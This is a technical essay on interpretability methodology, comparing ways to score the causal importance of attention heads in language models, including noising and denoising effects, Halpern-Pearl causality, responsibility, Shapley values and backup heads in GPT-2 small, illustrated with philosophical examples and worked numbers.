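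When Northcott's formula is applied to a network, it ranks components by a noising test alone. Northcott developed the measure for social science and history, so this is an extension of his work and not a claim he makes. Suppose the actual outcome is that the model prefers "Mary" and the contrast is that it prefers "John". The actual cause is the component's clean value, the contrast cause is its corrupted value, and the background is the clean run. The term for the actual outcome is then the probability that the intact model prefers "Mary". This probability is the same for every head, neuron and layer, so it adds the same amount to every score. The ranking therefore depends only on how often the model switches to "John" when the component takes its corrupted value, which is what a noising test measures.

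Northcott's examples have the same structure. To explain why the first atomic bombing took place on 6 August 1945 rather than a few days later, he compares the fine weather with Japan's reluctance to surrender. He assumes for simplicity that the bombing was certain given the actual conditions, so both causes get 1 for the actual outcome. He puts the probability of a bombing a few days later at 0.9 if the weather had been bad, and at 0.1 if Japan had been willing to surrender. The weather therefore scores 1.9 and the reluctance 1.1, and the scores differ only in the term for the contrast.

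In *Degree of explanation*, Northcott notes that a version of his measure reduces to this term whenever the system is deterministic. A network with fixed weights is deterministic on any one prompt. The point about ranking also holds when the researcher averages over many prompts and the intact model gets some of them wrong, because the term for the actual outcome is then less than 1 but still the same for all components.

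If one uses the corrupted background instead, the other term becomes constant. The probability that the model prefers "John" with everything corrupted is the same for every component, so the ranking depends only on how often restoring the component brings back "Mary". Suppose the model prefers "Mary" on 95% of clean prompts and 5% of corrupted ones, and two heads give these results:

| | Head A | Head B |
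|---|---|---|
| Prefers "John" when the head alone is corrupted | 60% | 25% |
| Prefers "Mary" when the head alone is clean | 15% | 70% |
| Explanatory strength in the clean background | 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 | 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.20 |
| Explanatory strength in the corrupted background | 0.15 + 0.95 = 1.10 | 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65 |
| One term from each background | 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75 | 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 |

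The last row is the only one in which both sufficiency and necessity affect the ranking. It takes the term for the actual outcome from the corrupted background and the term for the contrast from the clean one. The resulting order is the same as when the noising and denoising effects are added, because each score is exactly 0.10 higher than the corresponding sum. Head A's effects are 0.55 and 0.10, which sum to 0.65, and head B's are 0.20 and 0.65, which sum to 0.85.

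However, the last row breaks Northcott's rule that both terms must use the same background. Interpretability researchers may have good reasons to mix backgrounds, but his definition of explanatory strength doesn't provide them. Under that definition, a single background can give only one of the two effects at a time, so the definition gives no independent support to any way of combining them.

The measure does differ from a plain noising effect in how it treats overshooting. For outcomes on a numerical scale, Northcott uses distances from the target instead of probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation. Suppose the gap is 6, and corrupting one component lowers the logit difference by 5 while corrupting another lowers it by 7. Both results miss the corrupted level by 1, so the two components explain the gap equally well, even though the second has the larger noising effect.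 This could matter in GPT-2 small, where the negative name movers make it possible for other heads to overshoot.

### Rules for combining the two effects

The simplest way to combine both effects into one number is to add them. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find the heads that models use when they copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. Their clean prompt asks for the address, and their control prompt contains the same record but asks for its category. For each head, they measured how much the log-probability of the right address falls in the clean prompt when the head takes its value from the control prompt, and how much it rises in the control prompt when the head takes its value from the clean prompt. They added the two numbers and kept the 20 highest-scoring heads, leaving out any that mattered at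 least as much for unrelated questions.

Others combine the effects so that a component has to do well on both. The minimum takes whichever score is lower, and the product multiplies them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a smoothed version of the minimum, which they call the bottleneck score:

bottleneck score = −τ log(e^(−noising/τ) + e^(−denoising/τ))

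The positive number τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum. When τ is large, the score behaves like the average minus a constant, so the researchers advise keeping τ small relative to the effects. Smoothing is useful in training because it lets both effects influence the gradient, whereas with a strict minimum only the lower one does.

The choice of rule can decide which component ranks first. For example, an uneven component might have a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0.2, while a balanced one has effects of 0.6 and 0.55.

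| Rule | Uneven (1, 0.2) | Balanced (0.6, 0.55) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.15 | Uneven |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.55 | Balanced |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.33 | Balanced |
| Bottleneck score, τ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Balanced |
| Bottleneck score, τ = 5 | −2.88 | −2.89 | Uneven |

A strong effect in one background makes up for a weak effect in the other under the sum, but not under the minimum. The bottleneck score can give either ranking, depending on whether τ is above or below about 3.2.

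If one component scores higher than another on both tests, the sum, the minimum and the bottleneck score all rank it higher. These three measures can disagree only when noising and denoising rank the components differently, which is when a researcher needs a rule to decide between them. The product lacks this property because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A component with effects of −0.5 and −0.4 gets a product of 0.2, the same as the uneven component in the table, although it works against the behaviour in both backgrounds. The product is therefore suitable only when no component has a negative score, and some components of GPT-2 small do.

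The minimum has a different drawback. Both components of an AND circuit have effects of 1 and 0, and both components of an OR circuit have effects of 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for all of them, although each pair produces the whole behaviour. Each component of an additive circuit gets 0.5. The minimum is therefore higher for components that work independently, as well as for those with large effects. This makes it a poor measure of how much a component contributes to the circuit. It would be a reasonable choice for finding a single component that can switch a behaviour both on and off, since such a component must pass both tests.

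The sum avoids this problem, but it requires both effects to be on comparable scales, and a shared unit does not always ensure that. If corrupting a head in the clean run lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 50%, its log-probability falls by 0.7. If restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the probability from 0.01% to 1%, its log-probability rises by 4.6. The sum would mostly reflect the denoising effect, although most people would consider the drop from 99% to 50% more serious. If there are only two possible answers, the logit difference changes by 4.6 in both cases, so the two effects would count equally.

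There is little evidence yet that combining the effects helps. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues trained rankings of attention heads on three models and five tasks, scoring sets of heads by noising alone, by the sum or by the bottleneck score. Noising alone did at least as well as either combination. Two of their three tests measured what the model loses when the chosen heads are corrupted, which favours a method trained on that same loss. But noising alone also did at least as well on the third test, faithfulness, which corrupts the other heads instead. These results concern sets of heads, so they may not carry over to scores for single heads.

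### What the common form leaves open

The argument for unity shows that noising, denoising and the probability scores have the same form, and that the interaction exactly accounts for the difference between noising and denoising. It does not show that a component has one score, because the common form gives an effect for every background. To rank components by a single number each, someone has to choose a background or a way to combine the effects from several backgrounds.

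One proposal is that the denoising effect is the component's real contribution. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues describe it as the effect that flows only through the component, and the noising effect as that contribution plus an interaction. The equation is correct, but one could just as well start from the noising effect and say that denoising leaves something out. When the prompts are reversible, which effect is "pure" depends on which prompt the researcher calls corrupted, because swapping the labels turns the pure effect into the other one and changes the sign of the interaction.

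Northcott objects to a similar proposal for causes in general, which credits each cause only with the effect it would have alone and assigns the rest to a joint interaction. He argues that the size of the joint share would depend on an arbitrary choice of which causes to single out, and that the proposal treats each cause as having one strength regardless of context. The green fertilizer contributes 2 inches to one plant and 10 to another, rather than 2 inches to both and a separate 8 inches that no single cause contributes.

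He favours the background that actually occurred, which for the clean prompt means the noising effect. This is a good rule for explaining one output, but for the model's output on the corrupted prompt it selects the corrupted background. Because the choice of background depends on which output is being explained, the rule cannot produce one ranking for the pair.

Averaging over backgrounds is also unsafe, because an effect can change direction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues cite research on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection for younger people and lower it for older ones. An average over both groups could be close to zero and would not describe either group. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers should stop treating such interactions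 as a statistical nuisance, since they can be clinically useful. For a network, that would mean reporting the interaction next to the score.

Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both backgrounds on one pair of prompts takes only 290 runs, two for each head and two that all heads share. The researcher can then see which pairs of heads keep the same order in both backgrounds and which reverse order.

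The two scores can agree perfectly and still miss what a component does. Suppose three heads each send a signal for "Mary", and the model gives that answer whenever at least two of the signals are present. Corrupting one head in the clean run leaves two signals, and restoring one head in the corrupted run gives only one, so neither change alters the answer. Each head has a noising effect of 0, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of 0, yet the three heads produce the entire behaviour. A head affects the answer only when exactly one of the other two is clean, but noising tests it with both of the others clean and denoising tests it with both corrupted.

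## Scoring components together with the components they interact with

A researcher can give credit to a head in that three-head circuit only by changing other heads as well, which means scoring it as part of a set. Some researchers think all components should be scored this way. A component's effect when everything else is clean is only one of its many effects, and it may be unrepresentative in a network with many backups. The difficulty is deciding which sets to test and how to divide the credit within them.

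### Preemption and witnesses

Philosophers study the same difficulty, which they call preemption, with a story about two children. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore seems to make no difference to whether the bottle broke, although it clearly broke the bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains how Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with preemption.

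They describe the story with equations:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits, or Billy's rock hits

In fact both children throw, and Suzy's rock hits but Billy's does not. If Suzy had not thrown, and "Billy's rock hits" were held at its actual value of "no", neither rock would hit and the bottle would survive. With that variable fixed, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The fixed variable is called a witness. No witness makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

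The full definition has three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, with the witness fixed, the outcome must disappear when the cause changes and remain when the cause stays the same. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "Suzy threw and someone sneezed" does not count as a cause. According to *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024), Halpern calls the two halves of the second condition the necessity condition and the sufficiency condition.

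The original Halpern-Pearl definition of causality let a researcher set other variables to values they never had, within limits, when testing whether something was a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the researcher hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The two definitions give different results when, for example, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Under the original definition both are causes, because the fire depends on the lightning if we suppose that there was no match. Under the modified definition we can't suppose that. The forest burns with or without lightning because the match was dropped, so only the lightning and the match together count as a cause.

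Networks contain both situations. If a backup head starts writing "Mary" only after a name mover fails, the name mover is like Suzy and the backup is like Billy. When a researcher corrupts the name mover while pinning the backup to its clean activation, the name mover's lost effect reappears. But if two heads both write "Mary" on every clean run, they are like the lightning and the match. Pinning one of them to its clean value preserves the answer, so the other still scores zero. Pinning witnesses therefore reveals effects hidden by backups that respond to damage, but a researcher has to corrupt permanently redundant heads together to measure their effect.

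Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, is an extreme case of pinning because it freezes every other head. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes more generally that one can study causation along a path by fixing everything off the path at its actual value.

### Degree of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number:

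degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the vote of each of the six supporters is already decisive, so each of them has a responsibility of 1.

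In an OR circuit with both heads clean, the behaviour depends on one head only after a researcher corrupts the other. That is one change, so each head scores 1/2, whereas noising would give both 0. In an AND circuit, each head scores 1. In the three-head circuit, corrupting any one head makes the behaviour depend on each of the other two, so each head scores 1/2, although neither noising nor denoising detects any of the three.

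Preemption gives a different result from an OR circuit. Holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value changes nothing, so *k* is 0 and Suzy's responsibility is 1. Billy's responsibility is 0. By this measure, a name mover with a dormant backup gets full credit, and one that shares its job with an equally active head gets half.

The measure counts changes and ignores their size. To use it on a logit difference, a researcher has to choose a threshold, such as the point where "Mary" no longer has the higher logit. If two heads are both needed to stay above the threshold, each gets a score of 1, even if one contributes ten times as much as the other. The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose a head and a layer can each do the same job alone. The head's responsibility is 1/2, but it falls to 1/11 if we count the layer as ten neurons that can each do the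 job alone.

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty separately, with a degree of blame, which is the average of responsibility over the situations that a person considers possible. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging a head's responsibility over many prompts is the same calculation, with the frequency of each kind of prompt in place of the marksmen's uncertainty.

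### Halpern and Pearl's partial explanations

Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanation in *Causes and Explanations*. Their definition is relative to a person who knows that the outcome occurred but is unsure which of several situations produced it. A fact fully explains the outcome if it causes the outcome in every one of those situations where the fact holds. If it causes the outcome in only some of them, the explanation is partial, and its goodness is the probability, given the fact, of the situations where it does.

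Their example is a television with no picture. There is a probability of 0.1 that the tube is faulty and some other, mysterious cause is also at work. The faulty tube is then a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. The mysterious cause lowers the goodness because it is not a variable in the model, so nobody can set it aside to see whether the tube matters.

For an OR circuit, the situations are prompts. Suppose the behaviour occurs on 100 prompts, with both heads active on 40, only head A on 30 and only head B on 30. If the researcher's causal model includes both heads, head A is a cause on all 70 prompts where it is active, under the earlier definition of cause. Its activity therefore explains the behaviour with a goodness of 1, and so does head B's. If the model leaves out head B, head A counts as a cause only on the 30 prompts where it acts alone, and its goodness drops to 30/70,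 or 0.43. An AND circuit produces the behaviour only when both heads are active, so anyone who knows the circuit and sees the behaviour already knows that head A is active. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a known fact cannot be an explanation, so head A's activity does not explain the behaviour. For the same reason, they leave oxygen out of the explanation of a fire when everyone knows it was present.

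Goodness does not measure whether the outcome was to be expected. For that, Halpern and Pearl consider explanatory power. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors equates this with the probability of the outcome given the explanation, as judged before anyone knew that the outcome had occurred. In an OR circuit, the explanation "head A is active" has a power of 1. In an AND circuit, its power is the fraction of prompts where head B is active, among those where head A is active. Halpern and Pearl object that a falling barometer would have high power to explain rain, even though it does not cause rain. One can avoid this problem by using the probability that the fact would cause the outcome, instead of the probability of the outcome given the fact.

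"Partial" here means that a fact explains the outcome in some situations but not in others. Northcott's partial causes instead make some of the difference in a single situation, as a head does if it supplies a tenth of the logit difference on every prompt. Goodness cannot measure that tenth, because Halpern and Pearl's framework classifies the head only as a cause or not a cause on each prompt.

### Shapley values

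None of these numbers divides a behaviour into shares. For example, the responsibilities of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election add up to 6 rather than 1. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives shares that add up to the whole.

Let *v*(*S*) be the part of the behaviour that the model shows when the components in the set *S* are clean and all others are corrupted. Start with everything corrupted and restore the components one at a time, in some order. Each component adds something when its turn comes:

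added by *i* = *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* contains the components restored before it. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

An AND circuit with two heads has two orders. If head A comes first it adds 0, because head B is still corrupted, and if it comes second it adds 1. Its Shapley value is 1/2. In an OR circuit head A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages to 1/2. The same method covers larger circuits:

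| Circuit | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, both needed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two heads, either enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three heads, any two enough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Eleven heads, any six enough | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The axiom that the shares sum to the total is called efficiency. Shapley values satisfy it because every order starts with all components corrupted and ends with all of them clean, so the added amounts sum to the whole gap. The other three axioms are symmetry (interchangeable components get equal shares), the null player axiom (a component that never adds anything gets zero), and additivity (if a behaviour is the sum of two others, each component's share is the sum of its shares in those two). The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies all four, so anyone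 who accepts the axioms has no choice left about how to weight the sets.

The scores of a name mover and a dormant backup depend on how the researcher defines "clean" for the backup. If a clean backup is free to recompute, it takes over when the name mover is corrupted, so either head is enough and each gets 1/2. If a clean component is instead held at its value from the clean run, the backup stays inactive. Restoring it then adds nothing, so the name mover gets 1 and the backup gets 0. Both results satisfy the axioms, because the axioms apply only after the researcher has defined *v*.

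Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for real models. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads to evaluate. Gong and colleagues cite one attempt to apply the idea to networks, Neuron Shapley, which averages a neuron's effects across many sets of neurons.

### The witness-integrated effect

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues combine sets with witnesses in *Slaying the Hydra*. They call the result a witness-integrated effect. For noising, a researcher calculates it as follows:

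1. Draw a set of components to corrupt.
2. Draw a set of witnesses from the components downstream of that set.
3. Run the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
4. Run the clean prompt again with the chosen set at its corrupted values and the witnesses pinned to their clean values. Everything else recomputes.
5. Subtract the second logit difference from the first.
6. Repeat with other draws and other prompts, and average the results.

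For denoising, the run starts from the corrupted prompt, and the witnesses keep their corrupted values. The method uses averaging because nobody knows in advance which components will compensate. The researchers credit this step to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), by Urbaniak and others.

They tested the effect on the name movers in GPT-2 small. Without witnesses, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, so a researcher would have concluded that the backups were responsible for most of the behavior. With witnesses, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The primaries' score rose because the backups could no longer replace the output that the primaries had stopped writing.

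The new order matches the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to these heads, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They identified the primaries with path patching, which pins all other heads, so a second method that pins heads is likely to favour the same ones. The result still shows that compensation was large enough to reverse the order of the two groups.

One way to divide a set's score among its members is to compare the sets that contain a given head with sets of the same size that do not. The researchers match the sizes because removing a larger set does more damage, whichever heads it contains. They warn that a component with no causal role may still get a nonzero score. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 to the logit difference and two others contribute nothing. Pairs that contain a particular idle head have room for only one useful head, and removing them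 lowers the logit difference by 2/3 on average. Pairs without that idle head have room for both useful heads, and removing them lowers it by 4/3 on average. The idle head therefore scores 2/3 − 4/3 = −2/3. Both idle heads get this score, so they still rank below the useful heads, but the score does not measure a head's share of the behaviour.

Because drawing enough sets is too slow for large models, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also trained a program to search for the sets with the greatest effects. It starts with large sets, where joint effects are visible, and moves to smaller ones to separate the members. They tried pinning none, half or all of the eligible witnesses. They judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, by how much of the behaviour the model lost when they corrupted the circuit, and by how far that loss exceeded the damage to other tasks.

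Pinning every witness made the circuits worse on all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made them more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures. The researchers' default settings for all three models pin no witnesses. The estimated losses in GPT-2 and Llama were only about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so they are weak evidence that pinning does harm and no evidence that it generally helps.

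There are two likely reasons. First, when a training set happens to contain both a primary and its backup, corrupting them together already shows their joint effect, so the witnesses add little. Second, the tests let everything outside the circuit recompute. A program trained with the backups pinned learns which heads matter when nothing can compensate, but the tests score it on finding heads whose removal does damage even when other components compensate.

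### Sorting connections into gates

Other methods avoid sampling so many sets by assuming something about how components interact. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, assume that the connections into a component form AND gates, OR gates or "ADDER" gates, in which each connection contributes separately. They search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the two results:

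- connections found only by noising belong to AND gates
- connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates
- connections found by both belong to ADDER gates

The logic is the same as for single heads in AND and OR circuits, but it produces a classification instead of a score. It also explains why a circuit can be faithful and still leave out relevant connections. To reproduce a behaviour, a circuit needs every connection of an AND gate but only one from each OR gate. A search that rewards small, faithful circuits will therefore keep only one of several redundant connections, and which one it keeps can depend on the order of the search. For the circuit's removal to destroy the behaviour, the circuit must include every connection of an OR gate but only one from each AND gate.

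Chen and colleagues checked the classification on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more than removing one. The connections into an OR gate also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. One would expect this if the heads feeding an OR gate back each other up and the heads feeding an AND gate perform steps that depend on each other.

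Searching with both interventions also made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on this task, one common search method produced circuits that differed from each other by about 22 more connections on average when it used noising alone than when it used both interventions. Removing the combined circuits damaged the behaviour more, as expected if they contain more of the redundant parts. Faithfulness hardly changed, though, and the researchers concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

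The classification works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If noising returns many more, some ADDER connections will appear only in its list and look like parts of AND gates. The proportions of the three gates also depended on the search method, so they are not yet a reliable description of the model. Both searches miss the three-head circuit, where any two signals are enough, if they test connections one at a time. This circuit can be written as an OR of three ANDs, but the network doesn't necessarily contain a component for each AND.

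### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues make a different assumption, that the researcher already knows the primary components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much the effect of ablating another component grows once the primaries are gone:

growth = (size of effect with the primaries removed) − (size of effect with the primaries present)

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a backup scores highly. A component's effect can grow because it interacts with one primary, with a pair of them or with all three together. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the effect equals the sum of all these interactions, so a researcher can get the total without testing each combination. The method requires two runs per candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

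This method ranked known backups above other heads 94% of the time. A control experiment tested whether it was only detecting heads that respond to any damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the experiment used the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. With these sets as the primaries, the known backups outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

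The eight heads with the greatest growth also did more of the repair than the eight documented backups. After the name movers were removed, freezing the high-growth heads at their original outputs eliminated 0.90 of the logit difference, while freezing the documented backups eliminated 0.57. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In tests on four mechanisms, growth agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

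Conditional co-ablation also does not rank the primaries themselves. It identifies the heads that replace them, so researchers must first find the primaries by another method.

### How large the interactions are

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured interactions between particular heads in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They define a cross-interaction as

cross-interaction = (effect of corrupting both) − (effect of corrupting A) − (effect of corrupting B)

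A positive value means each head matters more once the other is corrupted, as in an OR circuit, and a negative value means each matters less, as in an AND circuit. The signs are reversed for a component's interaction with its background.

The S-inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads had a negative cross-interaction, the largest being −0.503. This fits a chain in which neither step is useful without the other.

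The backups were less uniform. Three of the four that most resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, barely responded when the name movers failed, although one would expect them to take over. Their cross-interactions were at most 0.02, so they contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are working. Head 10.2 did respond, and its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from reducing the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The label "backup" therefore covers both heads that always contribute and heads that compensate when the name movers fail, and a method built to find one kind may miss the other.

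An interaction between two large groups can exceed the effect of one of them. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted, moving the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so no single score for the outside heads could describe their effect in both conditions.

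### Impossible states and the choice of weights

Critics can object that pinning puts the network into states it never enters by itself. In an intact model, a backup becomes active when the name mover fails, but pinning keeps it inactive. A score measured in such a state might therefore not describe how the network normally works.

One reply is that ordinary patching already mixes activations from two prompts, so pinning adds to a problem that every intervention-based score has. Halpern's 2015 definition also limits the problem, because each pinned variable keeps a value it actually had, and only the combination is new. *Causality Without Causal Models* concedes that fixing variables at their actual values "seems at first somewhat ad hoc" and defends it by its results, in particular its use for isolating a path. Measuring what a head contributes through one path requires blocking the others.

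But pinning can also give a component credit it doesn't deserve. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure, later layers always cancel a component's contribution *u*. If we remove the component but pin the response, the output becomes −*u*. The component then gets a score of *u*, although it makes no net difference to the output and the model would never produce −*u* by itself. Pinning therefore gives credit both to a component with a backup and to a component whose signal the network always cancels. Researchers who report a pinned score should also report the ordinary one, and they have to find out separately whether the component is backed up or canceled.

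Another reply is to exclude far-fetched states. Halpern gives the example of an assassin who decides not to poison a man's coffee, into which a bodyguard has put an antidote. The equations are the same as for the forest fire, since either the assassin's restraint or the antidote is enough for the man to survive, yet few people would say that the antidote saved him. Halpern therefore considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, which rules out the poisoning. He admits that this gives the modeler a great deal of freedom, because a suitable choice of what is normal can defeat any causal claim. For a network, the choice could be less arbitrary, since a researcher can measure how often a combination of activations, or one close to it, occurs on real prompts.

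The other objection is that any average over sets needs weights, and different weights can change the ranking even when the network and the measurements are the same. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to supply 64% of a behaviour, and two other heads must both be present to supply the remaining 36%. The Shapley value of each of the three is 0.64/3, or about 0.21, and each of the pair gets 0.18. The order reverses if we instead give every set of the other heads equal weight. Each of the three then makes a difference in a quarter of the sets and scores 0.16, while each of the pair makes a difference in half of them and scores 0.18.

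Defenders of Shapley values can argue that the weights follow from the axioms, but those axioms include a requirement that the shares add up to the total, which a researcher looking for heads to delete doesn't need. A better argument is that scoring components one at a time also involves a choice of weights. Noising gives all the weight to the clean background, and denoising gives it all to the corrupted one. Averaging over sets makes the choice explicit, and sometimes the purpose of the scores determines which weights to use. For example, someone who plans to remove ten heads from a model can average over sets of ten and let the rest of the network recompute, because that is how the model will run after the removal.

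## The case against a single ranking

Several choices can reverse a ranking, including how to weight sets of components. Researchers may not have found the right score yet, or there may be no right score because no component has a degree of importance in itself. A component has effects, each on some outcome, in some background, compared with some alternative. On this view, "head 9.9 matters more than head 10.0" is incomplete, just as "Leeds is further away than York" is incomplete without a starting point.

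The main argument for this view comes from Northcott, who argues that the strength of a cause always depends on the outcome, the background and the contrast. For example, kicking a ball is a strong cause of its acceleration but a weak cause of a change in its colour. Similarly, the difference a substitute makes to a team depends on which player they replace.

Northcott grants that this may sound too obvious to be interesting, but argues that people often overlook what follows from it.

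### Credit is not a fixed pie

Suppose that earnings depend on race and education as in this fictional example from Northcott:

| | No college | College |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 3 |
| White | 3 | 7 |

Suppose college adds 4 units to a white person's earnings and 1 to a Black person's, while being white adds 4 for graduates and 1 for non-graduates. College then has no single effect on earnings. Its average effect depends on who is in the population. If 80% of people are white, the average is 3.4 units, and if half are, it is 2.5, though college changes no one's earnings by either amount. Likewise, the average effect of a head that adds 4 logits on some prompts and 1 on others depends on the mix of prompts.

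For a white graduate, who earns 7, college has a strength of 4 and so does being white. The two strengths add up to 8, more than the person earns. This would be a mistake only if the causes had to divide a fixed amount of credit between them, and Northcott rejects that assumption. Neither cause has a strength greater than the whole, but the strengths of interacting causes can add up to more or less than the whole. The Shapley value would divide a fixed amount, giving each cause 2.5 of the 5 units that separate a white graduate from a Black non-graduate, but neither cause makes a difference of 2.5 to anybody.

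College and race each account for 80% of those 5 units. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted explanations in history*, similarly holds that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect. A researcher who finds a head that accounts for 80% of a behaviour therefore cannot conclude that the other heads account for only the remaining 20%, because another head might also account for 80%.

The battle of Waterloo also counts against judging a cause by its size. Napoleon's defeat required both the British and Prussian armies, so they have equal causal strength, whichever had more soldiers. Northcott calls this common unit, soldiers, a red herring, because the strength of a cause depends on the outcome being explained. If the outcome were the allied army's competence in German, the Prussians would matter more. Attention heads also have a common unit, the length of the vector each writes into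 the residual stream. But if the answer requires two heads, the one that writes the longer vector need not have the greater effect.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, reaches a different verdict on a similar case. A tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven and Timmy pours in three, which is all the water available. Each contribution is necessary and neither is sufficient, yet Demirtas thinks it appropriate to say that Suzy contributed more. The disagreement disappears once we specify the outcome. The two contributions are equally strong, like the two armies, if the outcome is whether the tank holds ten gallons, but they have strengths of 7 and 3 if the outcome is the amount of water in the tank. Similarly, two heads in a network can contribute equally to whether "Mary" gets the higher logit but unequally to the size of the logit difference.

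Coming earlier does not make a cause stronger. The historian A. H. M. Jones argued that barbarian invasions mattered more to the fall of Rome than internal decay did, because the invasions were partly responsible for the decay. Northcott replies that this shows only which came first. If the first link in a chain raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.2 and a later link raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, the later link is the stronger cause, but the sizes of the two increases could as easily be reversed. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token heads act before the S-inhibition heads, which act before the name movers, but that order is no reason to rank any of the three groups above the others.

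### What the answer is compared with

How much a cause explains also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In Northcott's example of the first atomic bombing, good weather had an explanatory strength of 1.9 and Japan's reluctance to surrender 1.1 when the question was why the bombing took place that day rather than a few days later. The same two causes swap places if the question is why it took place in 1945 rather than in some later year. Bad weather would have delayed the bombing by days, but if Japan had been willing to surrender, there would have been much less reason for it.

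In *Degree of explanation*, Northcott considers whether causal strength alone could give this result if one varied how precisely the bombing is described. If the outcome is "a first bombing in 1945", the weather has a strength of 0 and Japan's attitude a strength of 1, which is right for the long-term question. But if the outcome is "a first bombing on 6 August 1945", both have a strength of 1, because a change in either would have prevented a bombing on that day. Since the strengths are equal, one has to name the alternative to answer the short-term question.

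The logit difference includes the alternative outcome, since it subtracts the score of a chosen wrong answer. We can do the same subtraction for Hiroshima by defining the outcome as the probability of a first bombing on 6 August minus the probability of one in the next few days. This is 1 as things were. It would have been −0.9 in bad weather and −0.1 with Japan willing to surrender, so the two causal strengths are 1.9 and 1.1, the same as the explanatory strengths. A researcher who uses the logit difference has thus chosen the outcome's contrast, and choosing a different wrong answer changes what the scores explain.

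Suppose a model gives "Mary" a logit of 15, "John" 12 and "the" 10. One head adds 4 to the logit of every name, and another adds 3 to "Mary" only. Ablating each head in turn gives these losses:

| Logit difference | Head that favours names | Head that favours "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" minus "John" | 0 | 3 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 4 | 3 |

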